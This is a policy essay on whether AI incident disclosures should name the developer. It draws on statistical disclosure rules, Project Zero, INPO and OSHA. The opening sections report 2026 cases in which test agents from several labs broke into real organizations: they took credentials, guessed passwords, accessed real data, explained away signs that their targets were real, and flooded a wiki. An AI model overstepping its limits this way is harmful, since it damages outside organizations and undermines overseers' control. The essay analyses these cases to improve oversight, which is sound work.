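### What four developers disclosed in 2026

An unusual number of named disclosures appeared in the summer and fall of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

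Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, the public might never have heard of it. Under the candor claim, naming will suppress this kind of evidence, yet Anthropic published it under its own name.

Anthropic says it carried out the search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so one company's openness did lead another to look for problems. It's less clear that OpenAI had to be named. A confidential warning that some developer's models had escaped from a test might have prompted the same search.

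Anthropic was also too lenient on its models in its first account. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been told in the test prompts that they had no internet access and a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It found the transcripts of that incident while assembling material for METR, so agreeing to an outside investigation had already helped uncover it.

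Meta said less than Anthropic did. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside testing company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow its investigation. Counting disclosures by name would treat Meta's statement and Anthropic's long report as equal.

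Google, the last of the four, confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google didn't regard the incident as misalignment, so it said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google stressed that the model had stopped each time.

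Anthropic had faced a similar choice over an incident in which its model also stopped once it identified its target as real, and Anthropic published the case anyway. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern. Google's explanation may be sincere, but it shows how much a voluntary system depends on each developer's definition of an incident.

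It isn't certain how long Google stayed silent. Irregular told Sabin it had notified the relevant developers in late July. A Chinese summary of the Journal's story, 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), says Irregular told Google in May. The later date fits better with Anthropic's account that Irregular didn't know about the open connection until Anthropic's search in July.

Google's silence is also a small test of unraveling. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all spoken, so an attentive public should have grown suspicious of Google. Some people did wonder, according to 凤凰网科技, but they couldn't tell whether Google had anything to report until a newspaper settled the question.

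Irregular later confirmed that the breaches it had found in tests for all four developers were part of the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, by Constantin (2026), points out that the public had heard about them as separate breakouts. Reported that way, one supplier's badly configured test environment could look like a problem with AI. Irregular warned the developers in July. In August The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, reported that one testing company was behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the public didn't learn until September that Google's was connected to them. A short report in July saying that one contractor's error had affected four developers would have made the connection clear without naming any of them.

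In another case, outside researchers reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* 11 days later, along with six reports. The dates alone don't show that exposure caused the change, since OpenAI may already have been working on the framework.

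Nobody offered the four companies anonymity, so we can't tell from these cases how much more they would have reported without being named. There was certainly more to report. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though many may prove trivial.

### Subpoenas and a new duty to report

On October 14, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment.

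The order of events doesn't establish that the FTC punished the two companies for being open. The FTC had started its inquiry in the summer, and its questions about marketing and privacy go well beyond the incidents that the companies disclosed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the inquiry with scrutiny of incidents that had not been disclosed. Because the FTC pursues companies that mislead consumers, hiding a known problem could increase a developer's legal risk.

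A cautious lawyer might still look at the same events and advise a developer to publish less. This is conjecture, but if developers' accounts of similar incidents get shorter and vaguer over the next year, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect.

The inquiry could affect testers more directly. Curi's source said the FTC would later send demands to other AI organizations. If testers are among them, a promise not to publish a developer's name won't keep the tester's files from the government. NASA avoids this problem by mailing back the part of the form that identifies the pilot, but a tester can't investigate an incident without knowing whose model it is studying.

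The White House had already moved toward compulsory reporting. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The administration's Super Intelligence Force then said that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. In its statement, the force called the use of government systems fraudulent but mentioned no penalties for companies that fail to report.

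The task force told Anthropic it expected full transparency toward both the public and those affected. Anthropic published a report late the same day but didn't name the affected systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). If the government applied the same standard to every company, developers would have to report incidents under their own names, which is the opposite of California's approach.

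A statement without penalties probably can't replace a law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like those on the German wiki. Johnston wants those laws expanded. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of the most advanced models.

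A law would also have to deal with incidents that developers haven't found. To check for other incidents like its first four, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. A duty to report doesn't require a company to do any of this. If everything a developer finds will appear under its name, it can reduce its exposure by searching less, so a law that requires developers to be named should also set a minimum standard for searching.

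## Can a developer stay anonymous when there are so few?

If an institute leaves out Cedar's name, readers have only a handful of companies to guess from, and journalists, customers and rivals already watch all of them closely. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous more easily because more than a million people might have sent the same report.

### From nine developers to one

Suppose four more developers, Fir, Hazel, Juniper and Larch, join the institute's tests. The institute reports that Model X, "a closed-weight American model released in May", left its practice network in 40 of 100 runs. Any reader can look up the following:

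| Developer | Weights | Country | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed | United States | February |
| Birch | Closed | United States | March |
| Cedar | Closed | United States | May |
| Damson | Open | United States | May |
| Elm | Closed | France | May |
| Fir | Closed | China | May |
| Hazel | Open | China | June |
| Juniper | Open | China | April |
| Larch | Open | South Korea | January |

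1. Model X has closed weights, which leaves Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir.
2. It is American, which leaves Alder, Birch and Cedar.
3. It came out in May, which leaves Cedar.

Three of these clues together cut nine developers to about one, because each rules out about half of the candidates, though any single clue still fits at least four developers. The same three clues would leave more than 600 of 5,000 hospitals. Capability is another clue. If the institute adds that Model X solved more hacking tasks than any other model, readers can check which model leads the public benchmarks.

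Quoting a model can also identify it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right about 50% of the time from the first token (a word or part of one) alone, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the text. It did worse at telling apart four sizes of one company's model (59.8%), but confusing those models with each other would still reveal the company. These were ordinary chat answers from 2024 models, and agents' transcripts may be harder to classify. Outsiders also can't train a classifier on a model they have no access to, so an unreleased model is harder to identify.

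AI agents have made this kind of identification easier. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used off-the-shelf agents with web search to link six of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific published works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar attempt in which an agent claimed to identify 11 of 33 scientists, though two of the matches looked doubtful. Both studies concern people rather than companies, but the agents had to search among all the world's scientists, a far larger pool than nine developers.

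Some clues to a developer's identity come from outside the finding. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all named Irregular as the tester behind their incidents, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. On August 6, the blogger Willison (2026) listed the three companies and joked that Gemini "really needs to catch up". Google confirmed its own incidents six weeks later.

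### How subtraction exposes the fourth developer

Averages can also reveal a single developer's count. Suppose four developers report their incidents to the institute, which publishes only the average, which is 5. If Alder, Birch and Damson then publish their own counts of 2, 3 and 4, readers can work out that the fourth developer had 11.

- All four developers had 4 × 5 = 20 incidents.
- The three that published had 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.
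- Cedar therefore had 20 − 9 = 11.

Cedar has published nothing and the institute has named nobody, yet everyone can now see that Cedar had more incidents than the other three combined. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number wouldn't have helped much. The total could then be anywhere from 18 to 21 and Cedar's count from 9 to 12, which is still more than twice as many as any other developer.

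When a published total covers only two contributors, each can work out the other's figure without any further publication. In *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, a guide for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, Linehan and Dineen imagine two uranium mining companies in a secretive industry. The public would learn little about either company from a published revenue total of €100 million, but each company could subtract its own revenue to find the other's.

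Subtracting developers' published counts from a total works only if everyone counts the same kinds of incidents. Google, for example, didn't regard its models' break-ins as misalignment, so its count might leave out incidents that an institute would include. California's yearly report will be more vulnerable to subtraction, because one legal definition covers all its incidents. If every developer but one published its count under that definition, readers could work out roughly how many incidents the last one had.

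### What a statistical office would let through

Statistical offices have rules to prevent this kind of leak. Linehan and Dineen describe three that an office can apply before it publishes a total:

- **Minimum number of contributors.** The office withholds the figure if too few organizations contributed to it. A common minimum for business statistics is five.
- **Dominance rule.** The office withholds the total if the largest few contributors account for too much of it. A common version sets the limit at 80% for the two largest.
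- **p% rule.** The office adds up everyone except the two largest contributors and withholds the total if the result is less than p% of the largest contribution.

The p% rule is meant to stop the second-largest contributor from estimating the largest one's figure too closely. That contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to get an upper limit for the largest. The limit exceeds the largest contributor's actual figure by the sum of the smaller contributors' figures, so it is a close estimate when that sum is small. Linehan and Dineen use 25% for p in their example.

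Here are the same 20 incidents, divided into three types:

| Type of incident | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Damson | Total | Share of the two largest | The rest, as % of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left a test network | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 89% | 14% |
| Misled a user | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 71% | 67% |
| Used data without permission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 200% |
| All incidents | 2 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 20 | 75% | 45% |

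If the institute required at least five contributors per figure, it couldn't publish any of this, because there are only four developers. If it required only three, as American agricultural statisticians do for some of their figures, it would still have to withhold all 16 figures for individual developers. Under both the dominance rule and the p% rule, it would also have to withhold the total of 9 incidents in which a model left a test network. Damson could subtract its own 1 incident from that total and conclude that Cedar had at most 8, when the true number is 7.

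Removing the 9 isn't enough, since readers can recover it from the other totals (20 − 7 − 4 = 9). The institute also has to remove another total, which statisticians call secondary suppression. If it picks the 4, the public learns that the four developers had 20 incidents and that 7 of them involved misleading a user. Only two of the table's 20 figures remain, and the total of 20 incidents would still expose Cedar's count if the other three developers published theirs. The p% rule doesn't prevent this because it only guards against one contributor working out another's figure alone.

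The rules also stop the institute from publishing the most useful total, the number of models that left a test network, because Cedar was responsible for most of the cases. It could publish that total if the cases were spread about evenly among the developers. That loss is acceptable in business statistics, where few readers need to know which mine earns the most, but in safety the outlier is often what people most need to know about.

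Another standard, k-anonymity, which the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998, applies to individual records rather than totals. A set of records is k-anonymous if each one shares its identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. To reach k = 5, a hospital might replace exact ages with decades and postcodes with regions until every patient's details match those of at least four others. With a million patients, this can leave plenty of detail. But nine developers can't form two groups of five, so the institute would have to describe all nine identically. Even then, if all nine had failed the test, readers would know that each had failed.

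### What vaguer findings cost

The institute could leave out the clues and write only that one of nine models left the network in 40 of 100 runs. A bank still couldn't avoid Cedar, and outsiders would find it much harder to check the result. Suppose a faulty tool caused half of the exits. Other testers couldn't discover this by repeating the test, because they wouldn't know which model to use, and Cedar couldn't complain publicly without identifying itself. AISI's color-coded results of 2024 caused this sort of confusion immediately. Tech.eu reported that people were speculating about which versions AISI had tested, and quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that GPT-4o was among them.

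If the institute keeps the same labels every year, readers can follow Cedar's progress, but they can also collect clues about which developer it is. One report might mention closed weights, the next an American company and the third a release in May. If the institute changes the labels every year, readers can't combine the clues, but they also can't tell whether the developer that failed last year has fixed anything.

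### Four innocent suspects

An unnamed failure also casts suspicion on developers that passed. Go back to the original five, and suppose a bank is deciding whether to give a developer's agent full access to its systems or only restricted access. Compared with restricted access, full access gains the bank 6 if the model is safe and loses it 36 if it isn't. The bank knows only that one of the five models failed, so it expects full access to be worth:

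0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 36 = −2.4

The bank therefore restricts all five, and four sound developers lose business because of Cedar. If there were nine developers and one failure, the expected value would be 8/9 × 6 − 1/9 × 36, or about +1.3, and the bank would give all nine full access, including Cedar. With these numbers, anonymity hurts the sound developers when there are fewer than seven developers in total and puts the bank at risk when there are more than seven. If the institute named Cedar, the bank could restrict only Cedar in both cases.

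In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole studies how such suspicion can last. In his model, others can see a person's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also judge that person by how their group has behaved. Tirole notes in the 1993 version that members would have no incentive to protect the group's reputation if nobody could see individual conduct, and that the group's reputation wouldn't matter if everyone could see it perfectly. Replacing names with labels moves an industry toward the case where nobody can see individual conduct.

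In Tirole's model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh what they would gain by cheating against the trust they would lose. Employers give the most valuable work only to people they trust. When most people are honest, employers trust people with clean records, so opportunists don't cheat. When cheating is common, employers suspect even those with clean records. Opportunists then gain less by being honest, so more of them cheat, which justifies the suspicion.

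A single bad period can therefore do lasting damage. People who cheated during it have less reason to be honest afterward, because they have already spoiled their records. Employers can't tell innocent newcomers apart from them, so they suspect the newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty doesn't benefit the newcomers either, so they also cheat, and the next generation faces the same suspicion.

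For AI developers, the equivalent of cheating might be cutting corners on safety. If Birch spends heavily on safety but banks still treat it as a possible Model X, it gets less for its money. A new company that arrives after a scandal could face the same suspicion. The comparison is loose, though, because Tirole's model has a steady flow of newcomers and employers who know little about each person, while a bank can study five developers one by one, using published tests and scorecards. The model gives a reason to worry about lasting suspicion, but it can't show how large the effect would be in AI.

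The four sound developers can protect themselves by publishing their own results, but if they all do, readers can identify Cedar by elimination. The institute could protect Cedar by forbidding them to publish, but the four would then share the blame. If it lets them publish, Cedar might falsely claim that it passed too, and the institute would have to either expose Cedar or leave the false claim uncorrected.

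### Is a good guess as bad as a name?

Defenders of anonymity can reply that a guess carries less weight than an official statement. If the institute never confirms the name, Cedar can decline to comment, newspapers have to hedge, and someone suing Cedar can't simply cite the institute's finding.

Guessing is also less reliable than the example of the nine developers suggests. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI had reduced the agent's safeguards for a test, a possibility Hugging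 Face hadn't mentioned.

Companies sometimes release new models anonymously to see how people use them, which lets outsiders test whether they can identify the developer. DZRH's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* describes how people linked one such model, Hunter Alpha, to DeepSeek because of its timing and abilities. It turned out to be Xiaomi's. When another, Ox Alpha, appeared in August 2026, some technical evidence pointed to Z.ai, which had released a model six days earlier, but other people suspected Xiaomi again. According to SiliconANGLE, a developer who had compared the technical traces warned that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

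Even a hedged guess can have consequences. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Transluce as saying it did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI, although their tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

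Google stayed silent for a long time, apparently because it preferred suspicion to an admission. Its silence is the best evidence that a developer benefits when suspicions about it remain unconfirmed.

That protection probably works better against courts and the press than against customers and rivals. A bank doesn't need proof to choose another supplier, and rivals often know enough about the industry to make a good guess. Wrong guesses can also harm other developers. DeepSeek suffered little when people mistook it for the maker of Hunter Alpha, because they admired the model. If the institute had reported that Hunter Alpha kept breaking out of its test network, DeepSeek could have lost customers through the same mistake. The institute could have said that DeepSeek didn't make the model, but each developer it rules out makes the real one easier to identify.

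With so few developers, the institute can promise Cedar only that it won't confirm the name, and it should explain this limit before Cedar hands anything over. If it promises that nobody will identify Cedar and somebody does, Cedar and the other developers will have less reason to believe its next promise.

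## What lies between full naming and full anonymity?

An institute that won't confirm Cedar's name today can still publish it later or tell only some people. Organizations in other industries delay publishing the name, share it only with rivals, publish it only after serious violations, list who took part without giving scores, or give it only to a regulator.

### Ninety days, then the details

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately to the company responsible, which then has 90 days to fix it. The table applies Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, combined with a trial that began in July 2025, to a hypothetical flaw that the team reported to Cedar on March 1.

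| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About March 8 | Project Zero publishes Cedar's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw |
| May 30 (day 90) | Project Zero publishes the details if Cedar hasn't fixed the flaw |
| June 13 (day 104) | Cedar's last day to release a fix if it asked for extra time |
| June 29 (day 120) | Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw that Cedar fixed in the extra time |

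If Cedar fixes the flaw before May 30, users get up to 30 days to install the update before the details come out. Cedar can have the extra two weeks only if it commits to releasing a fix in that time (Google Project Zero, 2019). If attackers are already using the flaw, Cedar gets seven days instead of 90.

The early announcement is new. Willis (2025), who introduced it for Project Zero, explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver while the phone makers that use the driver don't know there is anything to install. If the chip maker's name is published, the phone makers know to ask about a fix. Willis concedes that some companies have nobody downstream to warn and will get only unwelcome attention, but says these companies now account for a minority of the flaws the team reports.

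Project Zero's record shows that a deadline can get most flaws fixed on time, but not all. *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public tracker, lists 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out by November 3. Companies had fixed 37 of those flaws on time (80%) and three up to 11 days late. The other six were still open, and five of them were in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Two had been open since March 17. The team deserves credit for naming its own employer, but being named didn't get Google to fix those flaws.

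When Google's Project Zero announced its 2020 policy, it said that companies were fixing 97.7% of flaws within 90 days, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. The decline may be due to the team's recent focus on chips and drivers.

Other programs have also had mixed results. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes on flaws that outside researchers find, allows 120 days. *SoK* (2026) found that the 28 fixes in its latest quarter took a median of 148 days, so at least half were late. Google's Chrome team took a median of only 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws that outsiders reported. Software maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that researchers reported to them in bulk. A deadline doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix the flaws. None of these figures compares companies that face a deadline with similar companies that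 don't, so they can't show how much deadlines speed up fixes.

A deadline for AI developers would need a clear definition of "fixed". A programmer can close a hole in a driver, but Cedar may only be able to make its model leave the network less often. The institute and Cedar would have to agree on a test in advance, such as no more than 5 exits in 100 new runs.

AI flaws also tend to affect several developers at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems. A researcher who finds an attack that works on five developers' models has to fill in five different forms. Only two of the 12 systems ask whether the researcher has gone public or is about to, so most recipients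 can't tell how long they have before the flaw becomes public.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect the existing systems rather than replace them. It builds on their 2025 proposal to accept reports of every kind of AI flaw, not just security holes. A researcher fills in one form and chooses which developers, government agencies and public databases should receive it. This would fix the problem that led to the fatal crash of TWA Flight 514, where a warning had reached one airline but not the other. But developers don't have to act on the reports they receive, so the system would still need a deadline.

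### Twenty-six chief executives in a room

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It rates every plant and shares the ratings within the industry but not with the public.

1. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each site about every two years.
2. INPO gives the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the company a report.
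3. At an annual conference, INPO's president meets the chief executives alone and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010 there were 26 of them in the room.
4. Any chief executive whose site got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.
5. At dinner, in front of everyone else at the conference, INPO congratulates the sites that got a 1 and doesn't mention the rest.

Around 2010, INPO rated about 40% of sites a 1, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. It hadn't given a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

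Companies risk more than embarrassment. The industry's insurer sees the grades and charges less to cover the best sites. If a company ignores INPO, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and then suspend its membership, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US nuclear regulator wrote with INPO. In 1988 several top executives of Philadelphia Electric lost their jobs after INPO harshly criticized how they ran the Peach Bottom plant, where inspectors had reported employees asleep at work.

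INPO says it needs secrecy because plant staff wouldn't otherwise speak frankly to its inspectors. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. When it tells other plants about the lessons from what went wrong at one plant, it leaves out even that plant's name, although every reader works in the industry.

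Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success, and significant events per reactor did fall from 2.38 in 1985 to about 0.04 in 1998. It's hard to say how much of this drop was due to INPO, because the NRC also regulated every American plant, and it can shut plants down and publishes its assessments by name. In 2026 it listed five reactors that had fallen short of its top category. So INPO is evidence that private ratings can work alongside public ones, but not that they can replace them.

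The two systems together still missed a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against radiation release. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized both bodies for inspecting some plants too leniently, and questions whether INPO can be impartial when it is funded by the companies it inspects.

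As with nuclear companies, an accident at one AI developer could bring new regulation on all of them. But nuclear companies mostly sell electricity in different places, while AI developers compete for the same customers, so Birch's sales staff could use Cedar's grade of 4 against it. A rule against this would be hard to enforce, since Birch would only need to hint at the grade. Developers also have no shared insurer that reads the grades, so a chief executive could sit through an uncomfortable meeting once a year and change nothing.

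### Press releases about the worst offenders

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces. In 2009 its national office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer and described the violations. OSHA sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. It didn't tell the public about the cutoff.

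*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the larger fine. If other nearby workplaces improve more after a fine just above the cutoff than after one just below it, publicity is the likely reason. Employers couldn't easily bargain their fines down to avoid publicity because they didn't know the cutoff.

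After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, a drop of 73%, according to an earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). By comparison, an inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Serious accidents also fell after press releases. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2022) reports that workplaces up to 50 kilometers away improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

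The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. The 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40, which Johnson called conservative. Even 40 would be a large effect for one press release, but the gap between the two estimates suggests that the exact number depends a lot on how you calculate it.

This is the best evidence so far that naming one organization improves others, which the Ontario hospital trial had only hinted at.

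Much of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016, so a press release reached thousands of managers who had never seen an inspector. With five developers, the institute can test the other four, and all five already follow one another's incidents.

The improvement also occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson argues that this is because bad publicity helps workers who can already make demands. AI engineers rarely have unions, but they are hard to replace and can threaten to leave, which might give them similar leverage, though nobody has tested this.

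Naming only serious violations also has weaknesses. Once companies know the cutoff, their lawyers will fight hardest over fines just above it, and a company that settles for $39,000, below the cutoff, stays out of the news. Publicizing a fine immediately can also be unfair. OSHA fined a Georgia poultry plant $73,275 and issued its press release immediately, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day, before the plant had time to contest the findings.

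### Listing who took part

An institute could publish which developers let it test their models and which refused, but keep the scores private. INPO does something like this. The public can learn that every American nuclear company is a member, but not what grade any of them got.

The industry's insurer requires companies to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, so INPO's full membership isn't good evidence that such lists work. A list seems to have less effect when companies face no consequences for not taking part. The Future of Life Institute reports which companies answer its survey, and four of nine still didn't in 2026. A list would probably work better if large customers used it, for example if governments bought AI only from developers that had agreed to testing.

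A bare list is also easy to satisfy, since a week with Damson's ordinary product would count the same as three months with Birch's unfiltered model. And a refusal may be the government's choice, not the developer's. The entries therefore need some detail:

| Developer | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | None; its government objected | – |
| Birch | Unreleased model, filters off | Three months |
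| Cedar | Unreleased model, filters on | Three weeks |
| Damson | Public product only | One week |
| Elm | None; declined without giving a reason | – |

A bank can learn something from this list about each company's attitude, but not whose model is safe. A reader might assume that Cedar's three weeks went well. The list also makes anonymity harder to keep. If the institute adds that one of the models it tested failed, readers will suspect three developers instead of five, and Elm will avoid suspicion because it refused.

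### Names for officials, totals for the public

In one arrangement, which California chose in SB 53, developers report to officials under their own names and the public gets a summary. This lets officials investigate and compare developers, and gives developers less to fear from the press.

China applies a version of this to software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and may not share them with any foreign organization except the product's maker. This is the opposite of Project Zero's rule, because researchers can never warn users about a flaw that the company doesn't fix.

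Foreigners can also learn of most flaws that become public in China. Of 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published in the year to September 2026, 94% appear in the main American database. But the figure excludes flaws that never became public, and a government with a private list of unfixed flaws could be tempted to use them for spying.

Another risk is that officials have the names and do nothing with them. The NRC requires its supervisors to read INPO's confidential reports when they visit a plant. In April 1994 the NRC admitted that the required review of one such report, on the Davis-Besse plant, hadn't happened. There is no sign that this lapse led to the corrosion there eight years later, but outsiders could not have noticed it, because they couldn't see the report or know that it was due for review.

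The public summary should therefore cover what officials did as well as what developers reported. A summary such as "Six incidents from two developers; officials inspected both and required repairs in four cases" would let voters judge the regulator. But with so few developers, people would also start guessing which two it meant.

INPO keeps its findings secret from the public, but it has a useful safeguard for informing the regulator, the NRC, about violations. If INPO discovers that a company has broken a federal rule, it tells the company to report itself to the NRC. If the company doesn't, INPO has to make sure that the NRC finds out.

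### A panel with four kinds of evidence

Suppose governments set up an international panel of scientists that, unlike the existing panels, receives evidence directly. It can't fine anyone or force its way into a company. In its first year it gets four pieces of evidence about Cedar:

- Cedar tells the panel about a near miss, when its engineers stopped a model that was leaving its network.
- The panel buys access to Cedar's public chatbot and finds that it often gives dangerous medical advice.
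- A national regulator passes on an incident report that Cedar had to file by law.
- A researcher shows the panel that strangers can trick Cedar's agent into revealing customers' passwords. Cedar has known for months and hasn't fixed it.

A single rule for all four would be a mistake. Here is one reasonable set of choices:

| Evidence | What the panel does | Who decides | Cedar's right of reply | What ends anonymity |
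|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered near miss | Sends the lesson to all developers without the name | Cedar and the panel, in a written agreement before Cedar reports | Checks the draft for errors and clues to its identity | Cedar agrees, knowingly misled the panel, or fails to fix the fault by the agreed date |
| Test of a public product | Tells Cedar privately, then publishes the name after 30 days | The panel, under rules it published before the test | Has 30 days to point out errors, and the panel prints its reply | The 30 days run out |
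| Compelled incident report | Publishes totals, and the name if the incident was serious | The regulator that received the report | Can contest the severity rating before publication | The incident harmed outsiders, by a published definition |
| Uncorrected danger | Gives Cedar seven days, then publishes the name and a warning | Three panel members with no ties to Cedar or its rivals | Has seven days to show a working fix or disprove the danger | The seven days run out, or attacks begin sooner |

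Reporting the near miss without naming Cedar follows INPO's practice of sharing lessons without the plant's name. Rivals could learn from how the model got out without learning whose it was, which they could use only against Cedar. The argument that anonymity encourages candor is strongest here, because the panel would probably never hear of the event otherwise.

The strongest objection is that if Cedar hears a newspaper is about to expose a fault, it could quickly report the fault to the panel and expect the panel to stay silent. The panel should therefore promise to protect the report, not the event, as the FAA does with pilots. If the newspaper publishes, or an outside researcher finds the same fault, the panel can discuss that evidence and name Cedar.

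Before offering anonymity, the panel should also ask Cedar to publish the account itself. Several developers published such accounts in 2026, so it shouldn't assume that every report requires secrecy.

The panel didn't need Cedar's permission to test the chatbot, so Cedar can't withhold the evidence. Thirty days is enough to check whether the panel used the right version and counted correctly. If the results also reveal a new way to attack the chatbot, the panel can withhold that part for 90 days and still name Cedar after 30. It should also list the other chatbots it tested, because otherwise Cedar looks bad merely for being chosen.

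Retaliation is the best argument against naming Cedar here. Cedar could stop voluntarily reporting near misses, and a government that is proud of Cedar could stop funding the panel or withdraw its scientists. An international panel is more exposed to this than a national institute. But if the panel gives in, only developers with powerful governments will get anonymity. Publishing the rule before anyone knows the results makes it harder to accuse the panel of singling out one country.

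The panel has the incident report only because a regulator shared it, so the law the regulator operates under determines what the panel may publish. Within that law, the panel should push for OSHA's approach of naming serious cases. Officials should rate the severity, as OSHA's inspectors do, because Cedar has an interest in rating its own incident as minor. Defining a serious case by what happened, such as a break-in at another organization, leaves less room for bargaining than defining it by the size of a fine.

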